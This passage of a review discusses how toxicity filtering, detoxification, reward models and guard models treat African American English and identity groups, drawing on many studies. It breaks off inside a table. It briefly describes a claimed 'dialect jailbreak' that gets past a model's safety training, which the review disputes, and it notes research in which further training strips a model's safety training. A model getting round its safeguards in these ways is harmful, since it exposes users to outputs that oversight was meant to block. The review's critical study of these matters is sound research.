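At GeDi's default strength, perplexities were nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues set the strength to 0.3, a hundredth of the default, when they compared its perplexity with that of the other methods. Their comparison doesn't show how GeDi performs at the strength people would normally use. The output at the default strength may still be readable, because perplexity soars whenever a model gives almost no probability to a word in the test text, even if it has plenty of other good words to choose from.

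### What readers thought of the output

Output filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities, so perplexity can't measure its effect. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge what the models wrote. They gave the models the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream ones, and had them continue each for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic, and which better matched the prompt's style.

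All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually made the text worse. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant than plain GPT-2's, and every method except DAPT produced less fluent text. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts by all three measures of quality. The largest drop was in relevance, where annotators preferred GeDi's continuation half as often for AAE prompts as for mainstream ones.

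In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man who is being disrespectful to a woman. GeDi continued the mainstream version intelligibly, with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", but continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

This test has an advantage over the perplexity ratios because the crowdworkers compared each detoxified model with plain GPT-2 on the same prompt. Plain GPT-2 was already bad at AAE, but that can't explain the result by itself. Swearing might explain some of it. The AAE version of that prompt contains the n-word where the mainstream version has "guy", and a detoxified model may change the subject because of the word rather than the dialect. Xu and colleagues also don't report whether the crowdworkers knew AAE, which matters because they had to judge its fluency and style.

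### Are biased labels to blame?

Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which too many of the comments labelled toxic contain AAE or identity terms. All four methods learn from those labels, so they steer the model away from both. This explanation fits the finding that stronger detoxification widens the gap. Xu and colleagues leave the direct test, correcting the labels and repeating the experiment, to future work.

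Another possible cause is that Civil Comments contains comments on news articles, while the test used tweets. Xu and colleagues accept that this mismatch probably accounts for some of the general rise in perplexity. It could also account for some of the gap between dialects, because AAE tweets probably resemble news comments even less than mainstream tweets do. DAPT is the most vulnerable to this problem. Training GPT-2 on a random sample of the comments, including toxic ones, would show how much of DAPT's effect is unrelated to toxicity. GeDi is less vulnerable because it compares toxic comments with non-toxic ones, so a word that is rare in both should have little effect.

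The mainstream versions of the test tweets are paraphrases by paid workers, which may be plainer and easier to predict than real tweets. This could explain part of the original threefold gap, though not why it grew. The test also used only tweets that Perspective scored as harmless. If Perspective wrongly flagged some harmless AAE, the test left out the tweets that detoxification probably affects most, and would understate the damage. If Perspective missed some toxic tweets, part of the rise in perplexity was intended.

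The identity-term result is harder to interpret than the AAE result because the identity-term tweets have no matched versions. The 2.1-fold and 4.3-fold increases come from different tweets about different subjects. A better test would replace "Muslim" with "Christian" in the same tweet and measure both versions. Xu and colleagues mention a real case of unequal treatment, a Microsoft chatbot called Zo that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

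Even so, the experiment shows that detoxification with commonly used labels harmed one small model's performance on AAE more than its performance on mainstream English. Both perplexity and crowdworkers' judgements support this. Welbl and colleagues also found a wider gap in a model about four times as large after filtering its training data with Perspective, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-2 or Civil Comments. A developer who tested these models only on mainstream English would have underestimated how much detoxification harmed them. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a current model.

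### Reward models that score AAE lower

The reward models used in preference training learn from rankings that cover helpfulness as well as harm. A reward model may give AAE a low score because it has learned to treat the dialect as abusive, because it has learned that people expect formal English from an assistant, or because it was trained on too little AAE to score it accurately.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score. They then translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) with a program that applies ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules. On average, accuracy was four percentage points lower on the AAE versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

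Some of the new mistakes concerned safety, with some favouring answers that were too permissive and others favouring answers that were too cautious. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" With another model, the higher-scoring answer about putting down a sick dog changed from a sympathetic reply to a flat refusal.

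All 17 reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chat model trained on those scores would learn to reply to AAE in mainstream English, even without a toxicity classifier.

The evidence is weaker for AAE that people wrote. Mire and colleagues tested reward models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly Groenwold's tweets. Six models preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the AAE versions, and two had no significant preference. This isn't a fair test either, because reward models normally score answers to prompts and these texts had no prompts. But the mixed result raises the possibility that the models marked down translated AAE because the translation was clumsy. In an earlier evaluation, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.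 Adding random typos to the mainstream answers, as Kim and colleagues did with image requests, would help separate bias against AAE from bias against odd spelling.

### Prejudice against a dialect and against a named group

To show that preference training causes a bias, researchers need to compare a model before and after that training. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) makes a rough version of this comparison between two now-old models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Only GPT-3.5 had been trained with human feedback.

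They gave each model a text in AAE or mainstream English, followed by an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it. They then measured which adjectives the model was more likely to use after AAE than after mainstream English. These prompts never mentioned race, but in a separate test they asked about African Americans by name. The table shows how favourable the resulting adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

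| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of AAE, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" and "passionate", but it still associated African American English (AAE) with "lazy" and "aggressive". Human feedback apparently removed a prejudice that annotators could easily see and left the prejudice against AAE almost unchanged. It can't have created the prejudice against AAE, because GPT-3 already had it. Hofmann and colleagues write at one point that models trained with human feedback show stronger dialect prejudice, but the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wasn't statistically significant. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

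The same research shows a weakness of perplexity as a measure of harm. Larger models had lower perplexity on AAE than smaller ones but stronger stereotypes about its speakers. If a developer reduced the gap that Xu and colleagues measured, the model could still judge AAE speakers unfairly. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 69% of defendants who used AAE and 62% of those who used mainstream English.

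Newer models still have this bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate Groenwold's tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and intelligence. The models generally rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap grew when they rated both versions of a tweet together. Naming the dialects widened the gap further for two of the three models, but did so consistently only in these side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier research, but the two results may be compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people rather than a dialect.

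All four of these experiments use Groenwold's tweets, at least in part, so they are less independent than they appear. Any oddity in the tweets or their paraphrases could affect all of them.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect more directly, using two small open models. One, Gemma, failed to complete a task more often when the prompt described the user as a Black man than as a white man. It rarely failed when the instruction was in AAE and the prompt gave no identity. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that AAE gets past the model's safety training.

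The results don't support that description. Almost all the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and very few were safety refusals. The AAE prompts also left out the description of the user, and mainstream English prompts without one produced about as few failures, so removing the description could explain the whole effect. The AAE condition used a single instruction, which included the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", and AAE speakers might not recognise that as their dialect. The more useful finding is that adding a group's name to a prompt can change how well a model does an unrelated task. Even this may be specific to Gemma, because the other model, Qwen, had no such failures.

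### Understanding AAE and writing it

Xu and colleagues conclude that detoxified models struggle both to understand and to write AAE. High perplexity on AAE shows only that a model is unlikely to write it. GeDi, for instance, leaves GPT-2 unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the next word, so it can't have made GPT-2 worse at understanding the prompt. The irrelevant continuations could come from a model that processed the prompt as well as before but could no longer use the words it needed.

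Chat models also tend to avoid writing AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received the start of an AAE tweet and two possible endings, one in AAE and one in mainstream English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

Across the whole dataset, every model gave the mainstream endings lower perplexity, even after an AAE beginning. This is partly because common spellings are easier to predict in any context. The models differed more when they had to choose an ending. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose mainstream English 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 did so close to 50% of the time, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time. However, Gemma-3 chose AAE only 43% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 tweets, so it may not favour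 AAE in general.

The experiment doesn't include versions of these models from before they were trained to follow instructions. Their preference for mainstream English could come from that training or from the web pages they first learned from, so the experiment can't show that detoxification caused it.

It does provide good evidence that the models can write AAE. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states after AAE and after mainstream English, then added that difference to the hidden states in four of the model's layers as it wrote. With this change, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 58% of the time, up from 39%. Three AAE speakers from the research team compared 200 continuations without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They judged the altered model's dialect a better match 73% of the time and the original's 10% of the time. They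 also flagged the original as exaggerated more often. A change this small could hardly have restored AAE if training had erased it from the models.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested recognition and writing separately. It used 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers, which are closer to ordinary conversation than tweets are. Models had to spot five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and the dropped copula, and, in a separate task, write the next turn of the conversation with no instruction about dialect.

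| | F1 for spotting AAE features | Turns written with at least one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.91 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 7.5% |
| The speakers themselves | – | 14% |

The model that was best at recognising AAE wrote the least of it, so a low rate of AAE in a model's output is poor evidence that the model can't recognise the dialect. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 turns. A model may also spot a dropped "is" without understanding what someone means. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that reasoning may draw on training with mathematics and code, which use standardised English. That is a guess, but if it is right, training unrelated to toxicity can also reduce a model's use of AAE.

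### Do AAE speakers want a chatbot that writes it?

Xu and colleagues treat the loss of AAE in a model's output as a harm. But Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding A Voice* that AAE speakers don't always want a chatbot to write AAE. They had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 ready-made conversations, in areas such as healthcare, education and customer service, with a little, some or a lot of AAE. Twelve university students who regularly spoke AAE rated the results.

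The students rated the mainstream version best on every quality, with especially large gaps for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as AAE increased. The versions with the most AAE had more than three altered spellings per turn, and Finch and colleagues suspect that these made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive. The chatbot was supposed to be a middle-aged African American woman, but students commented that most versions resembled a young man.

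The results were different for speech. Eight students who rated spoken versions preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. They rated the chatbot highest when it combined that voice with mainstream wording, though a little African American English (AAE) made it seem warmer and more similar to the listener. The students may have objected less to a chatbot that sounds African American than to one that writes a poor imitation of AAE. These are small groups from one university, and they rated other people's conversations instead of having their own. Older speakers, or people who use AAE with a chatbot every day, might feel differently.

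These preferences concern only how a chatbot answers. An AAE speaker who is happy with replies in mainstream English still needs the chatbot to understand the question, and a reward model that confuses good and bad answers to AAE prompts could make the chatbot worse at this. Writing tools are different because the words are the user's. If someone starts a text to a cousin with "But I ain't doing no dishes" and the software finishes it in mainstream English, the cousin receives a message the sender wouldn't have written.

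## What disappears when training text is filtered for toxicity?

Filtering pretraining data for toxicity can remove harmless text written in African American English (AAE) or about gay people along with abusive text, and later training may not make up for the loss.

### Kinds of filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models. They found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of training data, three of which target that text directly:

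- A word list removes any sentence or document that contains a listed word. The developers of Google's T5 used one.
- A toxicity classifier removes text that scores above a threshold. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the open model OLMo all mention one.
- A list of banned web addresses removes every page from certain sites, whatever is on the page. The developers of Falcon combined one with other rules.

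Many developers also use quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. These filters aren't designed to detect toxicity, but they remove far more text than most toxicity filters do.

### The C4 word list

The best-documented word list is the one used to filter C4, a collection of web pages from April 2019 that Google built to train T5. The list, titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. That use does little damage, because people can still type the words themselves. As a training filter, the list removes every document that contains even one listed word.

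Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed less than 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the others.

Length alone makes removal more likely. If a listed word turned up at random once in every 10,000 words, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of containing one, and a 10,000-word court judgment would have a 63% chance.

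To find out what the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the missing documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Some documents in these other clusters may still have contained abuse, but the list includes the word "sex", which is hard to avoid in medical advice.

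The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". Most were what the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these wrongly removed documents were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

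They also estimated each document's dialect with Blodgett's program, which learned to recognise dialects from tweets.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The overlap between dialect and swearing also affects the 42% figure. The list contains the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which is much more common in AAE tweets than in others, so the program probably treats it as evidence of AAE. If so, a document containing that word is more likely to be counted as AAE, and it is certain to be removed. The list never removes AAE documents that contain none of its words.

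Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists on web text at all, partly because the lists also miss hatred expressed in polite words.

### How much AAE is left?

Deas and colleagues ran the same dialect program on 12 open training collections. In RedPajama, 0.007% of documents counted as AAE. The share was lower in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, at 0.0009%, and highest in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, at 0.18%.

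The word list accounts for only part of the scarcity of AAE in C4. By Deas and colleagues' count, the list cut the number of AAE documents by 37%, from about 447,000 to about 281,000. Even without the list, only about one document in 900 would have been in AAE. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since natural AAE, such as transcribed conversation, is rare on the web.

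These counts come with a serious warning. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the program had selected, and found AAE features in only a minority of them:

| Program's estimate that the text is AAE | Texts in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45% |
| 60–70% | 36% |
| 70–80% | 37% |
| 80–90% | 31% |
| Over 90% | 23% |

The program was wrong most often when it was most confident. Many of the texts it mislabeled were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAE in C4 could therefore be well below the published figure, although the program may also miss AAE in documents that are mostly in mainstream English.

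Even among the C4 texts with AAE features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-made, and others were advertisements that imitate AAE, such as one inviting people to "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the texts the program selected from C4 also shared at least one run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but differ from everyday speech. The word list also changed which features were common. The dropped copula, as in "He nice", was the most frequent feature in the unfiltered texts but much less prominent in C4.

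Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters on documents from RedPajama-v2 and found that 13 favoured mainstream English over AAE. Only one of the 16 was a toxicity classifier, trained on Jigsaw's comments, and it favoured mainstream English. Most of the others scored texts on whether they were good English or resembled a high-quality source. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which is surprising, since Wikipedia contains very little AAE.

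The result is weaker than it sounds because the documents counted as AAE were those the dialect program rated at least 80% likely to be AAE. In C4, readers found AAE features in fewer than a third of such texts. If the RedPajama-v2 documents were similar, some filters may have been correctly giving low scores to lists of search terms. The comparison also uses average scores, which show which dialect a filter favours but not how many documents it would remove.

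### Which people do filters remove?

Names are easier to identify than dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, used software to find people's names, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. They measured how many of these mentions seven filters would remove. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

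| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
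| Quality filter, based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Every word list and classifier removed mentions of a group of women most often. All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of each group's mentions, though, and even the C4 word list would only have reduced women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality filter would have raised it to 24.7%, because it removed so many mentions of men.

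Part of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. Among Western women, the word lists and classifiers removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation wasn't among the most common in the unfiltered pages. A filter meant to remove pornography will remove some of its performers' names, and many developers would accept that. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects text such as a gay teenager's blog.

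The choice of tool affects which text is removed as well as how much. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while the FastText classifier from Dolma, an open collection of training text, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. One of the five most common matches for the Hatebase list was the phrase "married to", so filtering with that list would remove "She is married to a dentist".

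The quality filters were not a substitute for a toxicity filter either. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that a word list or classifier had flagged as harmful. Using it alone would therefore have slightly increased the share of toxic text.

### Do filters remove transgender people more often?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guard models, which check text against a list of harms, on sentences from a similar sample of web pages. They compared sentences mentioning transgender people with sentences mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people.

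| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |

The fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged almost nothing in either group. The word list and all three guard models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. If the bias is real, a word list could remove text about a group from the training data, and a guard model could then block the finished system's answers about the same group.

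The rates are far higher than the 2% to 4% that the C4 word list removed in the earlier study, apparently because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Sampling this way can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and the word list flags 30 in each. Other filters flag another 30 about cisgender people but only 10 about transgender people. The word list then catches 30 of the 60 flagged sentences about cisgender people (50%) and 30 of the 40 about transgender people (75%). These percentages are close to the published figures, even though the word list flagged both groups' sentences at the same rate. The guard models' rates could shift in the same way, because they tend to flag the same sentences as the word list.

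If each sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%, so the sample must differ from its description. A random sample of sentences about each group would give a clearer answer. Stranisci and colleagues did run the guard models on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, but they report those results by type of harm rather than by group.

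The results by region need even more caution. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The published tables don't include the number of sentences. Rates this close to 100% might come from a handful of pages repeating the same sexual advertisement, in which case they would tell us little about how filters treat Central Americans in general.

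Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged explained how doctors examine warts. Another, which all three guard models classified as unsafe, accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. The students kept it because removing it would lose a political viewpoint.

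These percentages don't estimate how often filters make mistakes on the web, because the researchers chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.46. Some of their choices are also debatable, such as keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad so that sex workers stay visible. Leaving it out would hardly make a model worse. The examples are good evidence that filters remove useful text, but the judgments of two students aren't enough to establish how much.

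### What happens to the model?

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the same data to measure the effect of filtering. They started from C4 without its word-list filter and removed everything that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. For one version, they instead removed the least toxic documents.

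The tests measured how much toxic text each model wrote, how well it detected toxicity after further training on labelled examples, and how well it answered questions. The table shows how each result differed from that of a model trained on all the text.

| Text removed | Share of text kept | Toxic output | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
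| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Documents with a listed word | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Strict filtering halved toxic output but made the model worse at recognising toxicity. The loss was greatest on deliberately difficult examples of hate speech, where one score fell from 84 to 76. This matters to anyone building a toxicity classifier from the model, because a model trained on little abusive text has had fewer examples from which to learn to identify it. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise detection during pretraining and reduce toxic output later by other methods.

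With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed a similar amount of text to the word list and harmed detection equally, but it reduced toxic output by 35%, compared with 26% for the word list.

Perspective both filtered the data and scored the output, so the gains may partly come from avoiding text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. The stricter filters also left less text to train on, which could explain some of the loss in question answering. Training is expensive, so Longpre and colleagues couldn't repeat each experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

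Filtering training text for quality increased toxic output, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters keep most harmful sentences. Books are one likely reason, because they score highly on quality but contain more swearing and sex than most other sources.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it, including some in the training data might also make the model easier to detoxify. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse.

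Their theory concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction among the numbers in a model's hidden states, and a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap as:

overlap of concept *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept *j*

Each v is a direction of length 1, so an overlap of 0 means the concept is separate from all the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with another. If toxicity overlaps with medicine, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity will also make it worse at medicine. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern's overlap fell when they gave the model more examples of it. They expected the same for toxicity.

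They then tried several ways of detoxifying the larger models. Steering shifts some of the hidden states away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the output on ToxiGen prompts, which concern minority groups.

| Detoxification | Trained on C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
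| Training on good answers | 39 | 38 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model at first but less toxic after every kind of detoxification. The benefit was small for training on good answers and large for DPO and steering. With weak steering, both models had a perplexity of about 14 on ordinary web text, so the 4chan text did little harm. Strong steering raised perplexity to about 18 for the C4 model and 25 for the model trained with 4chan text, which makes its results less impressive. Steering worked best with around 10% 4chan text, and adding more didn't help further.

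The models are very small by current standards, and Perspective is again the only measure of toxicity. The experiment also doesn't address over-flagging. Li and colleagues added abusive 4chan posts to a collection from which the word list had already removed harmless pages about gay people, and the posts don't replace those pages. The result does show that a cleaner training collection doesn't always produce a model that is less toxic after later training.

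### Why filter at all?

The best reason to filter is that later detoxification can be undone. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left the parts of GPT-2 that promote swear words almost unchanged. Li and colleagues cite research in which further training largely removed a model's safety training, even unintentionally. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. If the model learned little abuse in the first place, there is less to bring back, whereas a model trained with 4chan text is more toxic whenever the later protections fail.

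Filtering also reduces the toxic output it targets. Longpre and colleagues halved toxic output by filtering, though performance on other tasks fell by a few percent. Human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study agreed that filtering made a model less toxic. Even the C4 word list filtered out some text that members of a minority might want removed. Readers in Deas and colleagues' study found inappropriate or stereotyped AAE more often in the unfiltered text than in C4, though they rarely agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

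This is a good argument for removing the worst text with a classifier, but a poor one for using a word list, which removes more harmless text for less benefit. The classifier's threshold is hard to choose. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective's documentation suggested anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals. In their experiment, a threshold of 0.9 reduced toxic output by only 9%. Halving toxic output required a threshold of 0.3, which removed 39% of the text. They didn't measure how much of the removed text was in AAE or about minorities. Welbl and colleagues filtered even more strictly and found that their model became especially bad at predicting AAE.

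Developers can also label toxic text instead of deleting it. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta detected toxic content in Llama 3's training data but kept it, and used the information at a later stage. Developers can correct the labels if the classifier turns out to be biased, and the model can still learn from the text.

It is hard to tell which approach most companies take. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. The companies may still have filtered, and all four models are now old. Gemma's report covers the subject in a short paragraph that names no classifier or threshold. By contrast, Dolma's developers published their data and checked how their toxicity classifier treats different dialects of English. Dodge and colleagues could measure what filtering removed from C4 only because they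 had both the filtered and the unfiltered text, and few companies now release either.

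## Do language models that read a written policy judge more fairly?

A developer who wants to change what a conventional toxicity classifier counts as toxic has to collect new labels and retrain it. A language model can take the definition in its prompt, so in principle anyone who can write a policy can change the definition in minutes. If a rule against slurs flags friends joking with each other, its author can add an exception. In tests so far, recent language models have made far fewer mistakes than older classifiers on simple sentences, but adding a definition or an exception has improved their judgement much less reliably.

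### Fixed categories and written policies

Many guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, come with a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's online moderation service returns a score for each of its categories. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy as text and returns the probability that a piece of content violates it.

The fullest version of the idea is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies the text to check and any policy, which could be a video game forum's rules for posts that discuss cheating, and the model reasons in writing before it decides. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens that contains instructions, definitions, criteria and short borderline examples, and avoids vague words such as "generally". A policy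 on slurs might list an affectionate greeting as safe and an insult containing the same word as a violation.

Despite this flexibility, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The reasoning is also slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which texts need it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text and get every answer right. The larger version managed this for 46.3% of texts and GPT-5 for 43.2%. This is a strict test, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get every answer right for only 48% of texts.

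Smaller models can also judge content against a written policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They report that it matched or beat much larger models in seven areas of harm.

### What the hate categories leave out

Chance and Chang compared the policies of four moderation systems before testing them. None of the hate categories mentions reclaimed slurs.

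| System | Hate category | How it bears on a friendly, reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics | Should pass, because it demeans nobody |
| WildGuard | "Toxic Language & Hate Speech", with no definition | Unclear |
| OpenAI's endpoint | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on characteristics such as race; harassment is a separate category | Should pass, but the score depends on the model and the decision on a threshold |
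| ShieldGemma | Content that targets protected attributes, including racial slurs; positive references to a group are allowed | Could go either way |

These differences also affect other kinds of text. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compares seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different hate ratings, and the size of the difference depended on the group.

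Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked specifically at harmless text about people's identities. They tested Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Google's moderation service, Llama Guard and a moderation prompt for Anthropic's Claude. Their measure compares false positive rates (FPR):

suppression of a group = FPR for text about the group / FPR for all text

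If a service flags 2% of all harmless texts but 3% of those about disabled people, the suppression is 1.5. The seven datasets ranged from short online comments, including 445,293 from Jigsaw, to plots of films and television episodes. Proebsting and colleagues labelled the plots by age rating, reasoning that a service shouldn't flag the plot of a film that 13-year-olds may watch.

Seven of the nine groups, all but straight people and Christians, had a suppression above 1, with slight variation between services. Text about men and white people was also flagged too often, so the problem isn't limited to minorities. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. They made fewer of these errors on the plots and other longer texts than on comments.

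The ratios don't show that naming a group caused the flags, because texts about different groups also differ in subject. Films about disability may mention suicide more often than other films. The samples were also uneven, with 2,417 film plots about women and 239 about white people.

### Three hundred posts and three slurs

Testing whether a policy protects reclaimed slurs requires examples labelled by people who might use those slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a homophobic slur) and the b-word ("b*tch"). They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI. Each annotator judged posts for a slur aimed at a group they belonged to.

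The annotators judged whether the slur in each post expressed pride, camaraderie, or neither if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. They also said whether they would want it reported if the author were an outsider. Without assuming anything about the author, they also judged whether the slur was derogatory.

The table shows how much they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but can also handle missing answers. The first row combines pride and camaraderie into one "reclaimed" label.

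| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
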